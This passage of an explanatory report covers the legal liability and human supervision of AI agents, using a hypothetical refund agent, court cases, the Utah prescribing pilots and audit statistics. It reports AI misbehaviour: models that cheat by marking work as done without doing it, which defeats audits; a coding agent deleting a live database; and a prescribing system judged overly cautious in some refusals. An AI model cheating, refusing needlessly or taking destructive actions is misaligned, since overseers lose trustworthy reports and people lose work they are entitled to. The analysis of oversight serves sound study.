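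The law most plausibly allows rules set in advance to provide much of the required oversight, as long as a person can stop the agent at any time and software delays irreversible actions or sends them for approval. Courts have not been able to rule on this because the duty has not yet taken effect.

Writing an agenda may also give the deployer the provider's legal duties. Under Article 25, a deployer takes on those duties if it makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, and Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could count as one. A company with a high-risk agent should therefore ask the vendor to state in its instructions which settings customers may change.

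### The right to a human decision

Data-protection law already gives people in the EU some protection from decisions that no human made. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In these cases, the person can still insist that a human intervene, hear their view and let them contest the result.

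Refusing a $60 refund is unlikely to be significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but closing a customer's account for suspected fraud might be. The agenda already forbids the agent from doing that and sends any disputed refusal to an employee.

A decision may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR even if a person nominally reviews it. SCHUFA, a German agency that sells automated credit scores to lenders, argued that the lenders made the decisions. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, an employee who accepts almost every fraud warning from an AI agent may not count as the person who decided.

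### When an agent's act binds the company

An AI agent cannot own money, sign a contract in its own name or be a defendant, so the law has to attribute its actions to a person or company.

In the US, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule that applies when the agent's action is legally attributable to the party it would bind. If the refund agent offers a customer $60 to settle a disputed claim and she accepts, the retailer cannot escape the agreement just by showing that no employee read the email.

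The Uniform Act treats mistakes by customers and companies differently. A customer who orders 100 grinders instead of ten can undo the error if the company's software gave her no chance to correct it and she acts promptly. The Act has no matching rule for a company whose own agent made the error, so the company must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually helps only if the other side knew or should have known of the mistake. If the agent offered $6,000 for a $60 grinder, the seller probably should have known, but an offer of $80 might not be an obvious mistake.

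Singapore's highest court considered such a mistake in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program belonging to B2C2 sold currency at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, which the court held it had no right to do. To decide whether B2C2 knew about the mistake, the judges considered what its programmer had known and intended when he wrote the program. That program followed fixed rules. A language model's output is much harder to connect to what a person knew or intended, so the case does not settle whose knowledge counts when an AI agent takes advantage of an error.

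The retailer might object that its agent exceeded its authority. For a human employee, the usual test is what an outsider could reasonably believe the employee was allowed to do. If courts apply the same test to software, a spending limit that the customer could not have known about will not defeat the customer's claim. A notice on the refund page that an employee must confirm large settlements would help the retailer more.

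The agenda can also conflict with consumer law. In the EU, a seller is generally liable for faults that were present at delivery and appear within two years, regardless of its returns policy. The buyer can usually ask for a repair or replacement, and in some cases a refund. If a grinder arrived cracked and the customer complains on day 40, an agent that correctly applies the 30-day returns policy and offers her nothing could cause the retailer to break the law.

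### Careless deployment

A company may also owe damages for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care when it had a duty to do so. The best-known case about a company's chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt booked a flight after his grandmother died. Air Canada's chatbot suggested he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after booking, but employees later told him the airline did not allow this.

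The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline owed chatbot users a duty of care and, as the law firm Dentons reports, "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate". McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary web page.

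This small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and McMillan points out that the chatbot may not have used AI. The chatbot also only gave information and did not take action. But if a company is responsible for the information its software gives a customer about her money, it would be odd to excuse the company for what the software does with that money.

The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a party fails to take reasonable care if it omits a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This test resembles the break-even rule for reviews, although most courts rely on judgement rather than a calculation.

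The test might apply to the refund agent's permission to email customers in bulk as follows. Suppose, as before, that each request has a one in a million or one in ten million chance of causing a $20 million leak. The expected loss over a year's 120,000 requests is then $2.4 million or $240,000. An engineer could remove the permission in a few hours, so a retailer that left it in place would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

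### Defective products

Under product liability law, an injured person can claim from a manufacturer by showing that a defect in the product caused the harm, without proving carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from 9 December 2026, makes clear that software is a product, including AI systems and cloud programs. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it as part of a business.

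The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss of data that a person did not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or a company's own losses. If a defective agent deleted a customer's family photos, she could claim compensation from its developer. PocketOS could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its deleted database, nor could a customer who wrongly lost a $60 refund use it.

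Three of its rules matter particularly for AI agents. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that appear after the sale because of software updates under its control or its failure to supply updates needed for safety.

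EU countries have to put the directive into national law by 9 December. If a country is late, customers who sue a company will have to rely mainly on its older rules. Each government may also choose whether a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at the time. The 1985 directive will still cover products that go on sale before the new rules apply.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove that someone was at fault. It would have made it easier to obtain evidence about high-risk AI and to link a company's fault to an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely. Claims for purely financial loss therefore still depend on each country's law of contract and negligence.

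### A jury divides the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the clearest recent example of a jury dividing liability between a person supervising a machine and the company that made it. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside a parked car.

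Tesla blamed the driver for a fatal Autopilot crash. In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, the Insurance Journal (2026) reported.

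The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* page listed Tesla's appeal as pending in August 2026. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the verdict would create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida's attorney general, with support from Alabama and Georgia, has asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

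If the verdict stands, developers whose safety case depends on an attentive human may have to design for lapses in attention that they can foresee. An appeals court could still overturn it, and a verdict about a fatal car crash may not apply to an office agent that pays refunds.

### Discrimination through a supplier's software

Under US employment law, a company can be liable for a selection method that disadvantages a protected group, even if it did not intend to discriminate. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants allege that Workday's screening tools disadvantage older, Black, female and disabled people. The case will test whether the software's supplier can be liable too.

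Workday replied that it was not the applicants' employer. The court let the case go ahead because employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which could make the company their "agent" in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. Such an agent counts as an employer under the relevant federal laws, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court relied heavily on how much the software automated and decided when it concluded that Workday could be an agent.

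The court gave preliminary approval in May 2025 for older applicants to sue as a group. Workday has since argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from unintentional bias, a view that two federal appeals courts share, as HR Dive reported. On 22 June 2026, the judge allowed most of the applicants' amended claims to proceed. One of the applicants' theories is that the software used gaps in employment as an indirect sign of disability (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

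Fellows, a lawyer, expects employers to remain targets of such claims even if suppliers also become liable. The retailer could face a similar problem outside hiring if its refund agent refused requests in imperfect English more often than others. Where discrimination law covers services to customers, it would be no defence that nobody had told the agent to consider a customer's origin. The retailer can check for this problem by rerunning old requests with only the language changed.

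### Agents on other companies' websites

A company can also be sued if its agent uses a website without the owner's permission. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, reasoning that it needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's.

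On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet worked. The assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which returned instructions, but only the user's browser communicated with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

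The ruling is narrow. It concerns a preliminary order, and the judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the result might differ if the agent had more autonomy or if its developer's servers contacted the website directly. The ruling may therefore give less protection to agents that browse from their own computers in the cloud, as OpenAI's Dots do.

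On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to reconsider the ruling, FindLaw reported, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, a day after it began blocking Meta's Muse agent from its shop. Muse users saw a message that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

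That message bases the objection on the customer's own agreement with Amazon. A person who sends an agent to a website may break terms that she accepted years earlier, even if she has committed no crime. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, a data firm that won an appeals ruling under the hacking law after it collected public profiles from LinkedIn. A court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment against it. The retailer should check whether a supplier's terms allow agents before it lets one order stock from the supplier's website.

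### Vendor contracts and insurance

The retailer's contract with its vendor largely determines whether the retailer can recover what it pays to customers. Business software contracts often make the buyer responsible for how it uses the product, exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's liability at a year's fees. Responsibility for using a chatbot meant checking an answer before relying on it, but for an agent the same clause can cover payments and emails that nobody at the retailer saw.

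If the vendor charges $2,000 a month, the cap is $24,000. That would barely cover the two-hour failure described earlier, and only 0.12% of a $20 million leak of customer data. Such a low cap may be fair, since few vendors could accept a $20 million risk for $24,000 a year, but it means the retailer should limit what the agent can access rather than rely on suing the vendor.

Some terms are still worth negotiating. Fellows advises employers to seek promises about bias testing, a right to audit the supplier and an indemnity (a promise to cover the other party's losses). For the refund agent, the retailer could ask for an indemnity against errors in payment amounts and a higher liability cap for data leaks. A small customer may have little bargaining power, but it can still choose a vendor with better terms.

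Contract terms cannot take away an injured person's rights under the EU's Product Liability Directive. A vendor can agree with a retailer on who ultimately pays, but it cannot use that agreement to refuse a claim from someone its product has injured.

Insurance may not fill the gap. A crime policy usually covers theft, and a cyber policy covers attacks and data breaches, so a payment of the wrong amount by an agent may fall under neither. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. The retailer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policies cover a wrong payment or a mistaken deletion by its agent when no outsider attacked the system.

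### Whether a human reviewer reduces liability

A competent reviewer reduces liability by preventing harm. If she stops half of the wrong decisions, half as many people have a claim. When harm still occurs, having a human reviewer mostly affects how much of the damages each party pays.

In *Benavides*, the jury's figures imply total compensation of about $129 million. The jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver, which reduced Tesla's share by about $86 million but did not reduce the victims' losses. Under EU product law, by contrast, a developer cannot reduce what it owes an injured customer by showing that the retailer's employee should have noticed the defect, although it may recover part of the money from the retailer afterwards.

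More human involvement could also protect a supplier while leaving its customer open to lawsuits. If employers made every hiring decision themselves, it would be harder to argue that Workday acted as their agent, but applicants could still sue the employers. If the retailer adds a reviewer, she seldom bears the legal cost, because employers generally have to pay for their employees' carelessness at work.

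A poor review can even make the company's position worse. If the retailer's logs show that the employee had 36 seconds for each approval, or that she caught only 13.6% of planted errors and managers did nothing, a claimant could use those records to argue that the retailer knew its safeguard did not work. Not testing the safeguard is also risky, because a court could ask why the company relied on it untested. The company is better protected if it acts on the results and records what it changed.

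### The wrong refund by each route

Some of these laws have little to do with ordinary mistakes like the $600 payment for a $60 grinder, which would probably never reach a court.

| Route | Possible claim | Likely result | Effect of the employee's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payment | The retailer asks the customer for the $540 excess | It can usually recover the money, unless she spent it in good faith | She can argue that the payment was deliberate |
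| Vendor contract | The retailer claims from the vendor for writing 600 instead of 60 | Depends on the promises and the cap in the contract | The vendor will say that the retailer accepted the amount |
| Negligence | The retailer claims that the vendor tested the agent carelessly | Difficult, because the loss is purely financial and a contract already covers the relationship | The vendor will blame the approval and the oversized payment key |
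| Product liability | None | There was no injury, property damage or loss of private data | None |
| Discrimination | None from a single overpayment | A claim would need evidence of unequal treatment | None |
| EU AI Act | None | The agent is probably not high-risk, and the duties have not started | None |

The remaining $60 is harder to recover than the $540. The agent paid the $60 under a 45-day rule that was still in the retailer's agenda, so the customer can say that the company chose to accept her late return.

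The $540 excess is worth 18 hours of an employee's time at $30 an hour, so a polite letter to the customer makes sense but a lawsuit does not. The vendor contract matters more if the same fault has affected other payments. A hundred overpayments of $540 would cost the retailer $54,000, more than twice the $24,000 it could recover from the vendor under the cap.

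## Deciding when to reduce or restore supervision

A manager whose refund agent seems to work well will want to review fewer of its decisions, because each review costs $1.50. Before she does, she needs a rule for reversing the change and a record that justifies it. A low error rate is only part of that justification. Under a principle they call justified delegation, Zhu and Cai would let an agent do more only where evidence shows that its authority is limited, that somebody would detect a failure and that people could recover from it safely.

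### Building a record

The retailer can move each kind of action through four stages:

1. In a silent trial, the agent decides real requests, but the software only records its decisions. Employees settle the same requests as usual without seeing the agent's answers.
2. Under full review, an employee approves every decision before it takes effect.
3. With random audits, decisions take effect immediately and an employee later checks a random sample.
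4. With review of exceptions, employees look only at requests that lead to an alert, a complaint or an escalation.

A silent trial gives the fairest comparison between the agent and an employee, because the employee doesn't see the agent's answer and so can't be influenced by it. When the two disagree, a colleague who doesn't know which answer came from the agent decides which is right. This also shows how often employees are wrong, which is a more realistic standard for the agent than perfection. At 40 claims a day, one employee produces 1,000 comparisons in 25 working days, at little extra cost because she would have settled the claims anyway. But customers never receive the agent's emails or payments, so the trial can't show how they would react, or whether dishonest customers would discover a kind of claim that the agent always grants.

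Full review does test those effects. However, the employee now sees the agent's answer and may accept it without checking, so the retailer should plant errors throughout this stage.

In the audit stage, software should choose the sample, because an employee might pick requests that are quick to check. Reviewing only exceptions can't produce an error rate, because some mistakes never become exceptions. For example, a customer who receives a refund she wasn't owed will rarely complain. The retailer should keep a small random audit for as long as it uses the agent.

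### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes a certain kind of serious error in a share *p* of cases. The chance that *n* cases contain no such error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean record is

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 cases without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 3/300, or 1%. If the agent failed more often than that, it would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 300 without a failure. The actual failure rate could be far lower than this limit.

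| Cases with no failure | 95% upper limit | Cost of reviewing them | Time at 10,000 requests a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | $150 | Less than a day |
| 300 | 1% | $450 | About a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $4,500 | Nine days |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $45,000 | Three months |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | $4.5 million | 25 years |

The last row is for the $20 million leak of customer data, which we assumed happens once in a million requests. No retailer can gather that record, so months of good behaviour don't justify letting the agent send bulk email.

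For ordinary mistakes, the record will rarely be free of errors. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 5% chance of getting 300 requests in a row right. If an employee reports no errors in 300 reviews, the manager should check the employee's catch rate before trusting the agent more. A record with a few errors can still give an upper limit on the error rate. The 3 in the formula becomes 4.7 with one failure, 6.3 with two and 10.5 with five, so one failure in 500 cases gives an upper limit of about 0.9%.

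The rule depends on several assumptions:

- The cases are independent. If all 300 requests concern the same faulty grinder, they are closer to one test than to 300.
- Future requests resemble the recorded ones, and the agent's model, instructions and tools stay the same.
- The reviewer recognises every failure. If she catches a share *c* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*c* × *n*). After 300 apparently clean cases, that is 2% at a catch rate of 50% and about 7% at 13.6%.
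- The company decides in advance how many cases to count. An agent that fails 3% of the time will still produce a clean batch of 100 about once in 21 tries, so a manager who restarts the count after every failure will eventually get one.

### The prescribing pilots in Utah

On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which an AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The system may treat only mild to moderate acne, with medicines applied to the skin, and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*).

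Supervision of a Utah medical company's AI prescribing system loosens in three stages. In the first, which lasts at least four weeks, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). In the second, which lasts at least eight more weeks and runs up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample, plus every case that involves an escalation or a side effect. Becker's Hospital Review (October 2026) reports that the sample is weekly, while ABC News reports that it is 10% of prescriptions each month.

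If the reviewing physicians found no errors, the 95% upper confidence limits on the error rate would be about 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Combining the two stages is valid only if the company does not change the system between them. Both limits hold only if the physicians catch every error. If they caught half, the limits would double to about 6% and 1.2%.

The company's targets for moving to the next stage are 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and the state must also approve in writing. A system that disagreed with physicians in 5 of 100 cases would meet the first target, but its true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 10%. The system could easily meet the second target by luck. If it seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 on average, there would still be a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients would be seriously harmed.

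The numbers are small, but the pilot is defensible because a wrong acne cream seldom does lasting damage. Results from 500 patients would be poor evidence for a system that prescribed blood thinners. The minimum durations are also sensible, since a side effect may take weeks to appear.

Utah had already started a pilot in January with another company, Doctronic, whose AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians review the system's decisions before prescriptions go out for the first 250 patients, and after they go out for the next 1,000. Physicians then check 5–10% of renewals each month.

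Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the pilot's first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed 91% of the time. When the first physician asked for more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of them found the renewal appropriate.

The 97% figure overstates agreement with the system because a second physician reviewed only the renewals on which the first disagreed. The second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. Doctronic would miss Nolla's 95% target on the first physician's opinion alone but meet it on the combined one, so a company should define agreement before it sees the results. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.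 The State of Utah did find that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other, and that most disagreements carried mild risk.

Physicians' groups have objected to the pilot for reasons that agreement rates don't address. The American College of Physicians points out that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could not see what a consultation would have revealed. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board urged the state to suspend the pilot. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce refused because a physician was still approving every renewal. It added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if the system missed its safety benchmarks.

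The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) criticizes staged pilots more broadly for letting human review become "episodic rather than continuous". But the law professor Michelle Mello counts staged review among the Utah pilot's meaningful safeguards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Continuous reviewers can also tire, as the testers of Claude Code did. Whether occasional review is enough depends largely on how rare and how serious the errors are.

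### What an audit misses

Suppose the refund agent makes a certain error once in 1,000 requests, or ten times a month, and an employee audits 200 of the 10,000 requests. The chance that she finds at least one case is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%.

The audit will therefore miss the problem in about four months out of five. If she recognises only half of the errors she sees, her chance of finding an error in a given month falls to about 10%. For a 95% chance, she would have to recognise every error and audit about 2,600 requests a month, which would take 130 hours at three minutes each.

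The same audit works much better for common errors. Misreading the return window causes 60 wrong decisions a month, and a sample of 200 has a 70% chance of including at least one. Once an employee understands that error, she can search the log for the rest.

The retailer can also find more errors with the same number of audits by sampling difficult requests more heavily. These make up a tenth of its requests but contain half of the errors. If the employee audits 100 difficult requests and 100 others, instead of 200 at random, the sample will contain between five and six errors on average rather than two. The retailer must then weight each group by its share of all requests when calculating the overall error rate, or it will overestimate that rate.

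Neither method suits errors that are both rare and severe. If Nolla's system wrote one dangerous prescription in a month, a 10% sample would have a 10% chance of including it. For such errors, a company has to rely on limits that apply to every case, such as Nolla's short list of permitted medicines or a cap on refund size.

### Why benchmarks do not settle the matter

A vendor may offer benchmark scores in place of a record. These are useful for choosing a model, but the retailer can learn little from them about how closely it needs to supervise that model.

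METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

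A 27-hour horizon means that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, and a 50% success rate would be useless for refunds. If the model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, the same horizon implies 99% success only on tasks that take a person up to about 23 minutes, and about 99.5% on a claim that takes an employee 12 minutes. These figures are only extrapolations. Zhu and Cai point out that the time a person needs measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can safely run unattended, and that the tasks in such tests are comparatively clean. The retailer's queue, by contrast, contains faked photos and disputed dates.

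A high average can also hide inconsistency. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of service tasks in which agents that sometimes succeeded were much less likely to succeed on every attempt. An agent that gets a request right 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight times in a row, if its attempts are independent. This is another reason for the retailer to run old requests several times, as in its tests before launch.

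Models also differ in how often they cheat, for example by appearing to complete a task without doing the work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

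The gap between Google's two models matters to any buyer. If a vendor moved its refund agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 3.8 Flash, the buyer would have the same product on a model that cheated almost eight times as often in these tests. The figures do not predict how often an agent will cheat on refunds, since safety tests are not a sample of ordinary work. Cheating can also make a record look cleaner than it is, because an agent that skips the photo and marks it as checked will pass any audit based only on its own notes.

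### When to restore supervision

A record applies to a particular agent, mix of work and set of reviewers. If any of these changes, the retailer should return to closer supervision until it has new evidence. It should write the rules for this in advance, because a manager who has already reassigned her reviewers will be reluctant to call them back.

| Trigger | Problem with the old record | What the retailer does |
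|---|---|---|
| A serious incident | A limit failed, or errors are more common than the record suggested | Pauses that kind of action, then approves every case until staff have fixed the cause |
| A new model version | It describes a different system | Reruns old requests, then sends the new version 5% of live requests under full review |
| A new tool or permission | It contains no case in which the agent used it | Approves the first 300 actions that use it |
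| A changed mix of requests | The average came from easier work | Recalculates the error rate and reviews the kind of request that has grown |
| A falling catch rate | Recent reviews may have missed errors | Rechecks a sample of recent approvals and improves the review |

A change in the mix of requests is the easiest of these to overlook, because the agent stays the same. The refund agent gets 5% of difficult requests wrong and about 0.56% of the rest. If the share of difficult requests rises from 10% to 30% after a holiday, the agent's overall error rate rises from 1% to about 1.9%.

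When the catch rate falls, the retailer should not respond by sending the same employees more approvals, which may tire them further.

Small improvements to the agent also count as changes. Doctronic's physicians judged that 31% of the system's refusals to renew were overly cautious, and a founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. A tuned version would approve borderline cases that the earlier one passed to a physician. Mistakes are most likely in those cases, so physicians should review all of them at first.

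The retailer also needs a trigger for restoring full review if errors rise gradually. At an error rate of 1%, a monthly audit of 200 requests should find about two errors. It would find six or more by chance less than 2% of the time, so six is a reasonable threshold. But if the error rate tripled to 3%, the audit would reach six in only slightly more than half of months. Combining three months of results would detect a lasting rise more reliably, though more slowly. Complaints and reversed decisions may give an earlier warning.

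Supervision can be restored for only part of an agent's work. After reviewing Doctronic's early data, Utah removed one drug from the list and left the rest of the pilot in place. If the refund agent starts to misjudge photos, employees can decide those claims while the agent continues to handle unopened returns.

The retailer can reasonably tighten supervision on weaker evidence than it would require to loosen it. A week of full review after a false alarm costs about $3,500, while an undetected fault in payments could cost more than that in an afternoon. However, the retailer must still have enough people who can do the reviews. Reviewing all 333 daily requests at three minutes each takes nearly 17 hours, which is more than two full-time employees can do in a day, and the reviewers need recent practice at settling claims.

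Frequent updates can also prevent the retailer from ever completing a record, for example if the vendor releases a new model every two months and a record takes three months to build. The silent trial helps because it leaves the retailer with 1,000 old requests whose correct answers it already knows, and it can test each new version on them overnight. The retailer should hide some of these requests from the vendor, which could otherwise adjust the agent to pass the test.

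With an expiry date, continuing requires a deliberate decision. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla's pilot ends after 12 months unless the parties extend it, and they must all sign any change to the safety protocol. The retailer could let reduced supervision lapse after six months unless the agent's owner renews it with new audit results. Someone who does not benefit from the savings should approve the renewal.

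### Certifying an agent's autonomy

Most buyers would rather not gather all this evidence themselves. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes that an independent body issue autonomy certificates. Each certificate would state the highest level of autonomy at which a particular agent may run with a given model, tools and environment. The paper's five levels range from the lowest, where the user is an operator, to the highest, where the user is an observer. The body could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation such as METR or a private company.

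To get a certificate, the developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifying body would run its own private tests before deciding. If the developer later changed the agent's tools or environment, it would have to renew the certificate, though renewal could be faster for a minor update. Other developers and other agents could read the certificate before working with the agent.

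A buyer would learn from such a certificate whether an agent reliably stops to ask, which product descriptions often leave unclear. Auditors would also have an agreed claim to test.

But this kind of certificate would share the scale's main limitation, which is that it does not measure how much harm an agent can do. According to the essay, an agent that needs one simple approval may be almost as risky as one that needs none. The 3/*n* rule also applies to certifiers. To show that an agent skips a required approval less than once in 1,000 times, they would need about 3,000 test cases without a failure, and they would have to repeat the tests after any major change.

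Jenkins and colleagues say that any certification scheme would have to settle when a single certificate is enough and when an agent needs continuous checks. It would also need someone to watch for changes in the agent's behaviour after release, with the power to suspend approval. They warn that agents can behave differently when working with other agents than when tested alone, so certifying each agent separately would not cover a chain of agents working together.

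Utah's pilots resemble certification in some ways, since a public body approves each stage and can withdraw its permission. They are practical because each covers one company and one narrow service. A general certificate for a refund agent would have to cover thousands of retailers with different policies, payment keys and customers. A retailer could still use such a certificate to rule out agents that do not stop when they should, then run its own silent trial on the rest.

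## Whether the number of humans in the loop shows maturity

A vendor without a certificate may instead offer a figure, such as "one employee supervises 40 agents". A buyer may take this as proof that the product works, while a regulator may worry that nobody is watching. The figure isn't enough to tell who is right, partly because "humans in the loop" can refer to several different counts.

### Four counts and two kinds of maturity

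Suppose the retailer runs ten copies of the refund agent, which settle 10,000 requests a month, and three employees supervise them. At least four counts could describe this arrangement:

- people employed: three
- human-to-agent ratio: three people for ten agents, or 0.3
- approvals per task: 0.15, if employees approve 1,500 payments before they go out
- interventions per task: 0.02, if employees stop, change or take over 200 requests.

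These counts can move in different directions. If the retailer runs 20 copies during a holiday rush, the human-to-agent ratio halves even though no agent has improved. If it stops requiring approval for small payments, approvals fall, but interventions may rise because employees have more mistakes to correct.

Maturity also has two parts. One is how reliably the agent does a stated task within its limits. The other is how well people notice, contain and correct its failures, which depends mostly on the organisation that uses the agent.

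A careful organisation can have an immature agent. During a silent trial, for example, employees settle every request themselves, so the number of humans in the loop is as high as it can be. This is a sensible way to start. PocketOS had the opposite problem, because its coding agent ran on a capable model but the company had left the agent access to a key that could delete its live database.

As an agent improves, employees should have fewer of its mistakes to correct, but the organisation still needs people who can audit its decisions, test the stop button and investigate complaints.

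### Who says fewer, and who says more

The view that fewer humans mean a more mature system is common in the debate about self-driving cars. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on the people who assist these cars remotely, argues that frequent human help undermines companies' claims about autonomy. It treats the rate of intervention as key information about a car's "true level of autonomy".

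AI companies make a similar argument about software. Anthropic sees longer unattended runs and fewer interventions as signs of a "deployment overhang", meaning models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also say models can do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell AI, so they benefit if customers agree.

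The number of human interventions shows how well an agent works only if people step in whenever they should and at no other time. Under that condition, each intervention suggests that the agent could not finish properly alone, so an agent that needs fewer is doing more of the work well.

Others see keeping people in the loop as a sign of responsibility. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in November 2026 that Google would not give up human supervision entirely, because it wants to keep AI far more capable than people under control, according to 观点新媒体's *谷歌DeepMind：递归式自我改进推动模型能力跃升* (2026). Public Citizen had a similar concern when it objected to occasional human review in Utah's prescribing pilots.

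It makes sense to keep some people with the authority and time to act, because a person can notice a problem that no rule covers and somebody has to be able to switch the system off. But ten reviewers aren't necessarily better than three, especially if all ten approve everything they're shown.

### How many agents one person can supervise

In robotics, fan-out is the number of robots one person can operate at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from unattended time, which is how long a robot works acceptably before it needs a person, and attention time, which is how long the person then spends on it.

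One full cycle lasts for the unattended time plus the attention time, and the person is busy for only the attention time. The share of her day that each robot takes up is therefore

attention time ÷ (unattended time + attention time).

The number of robots that fit into her day is 1 divided by that share:

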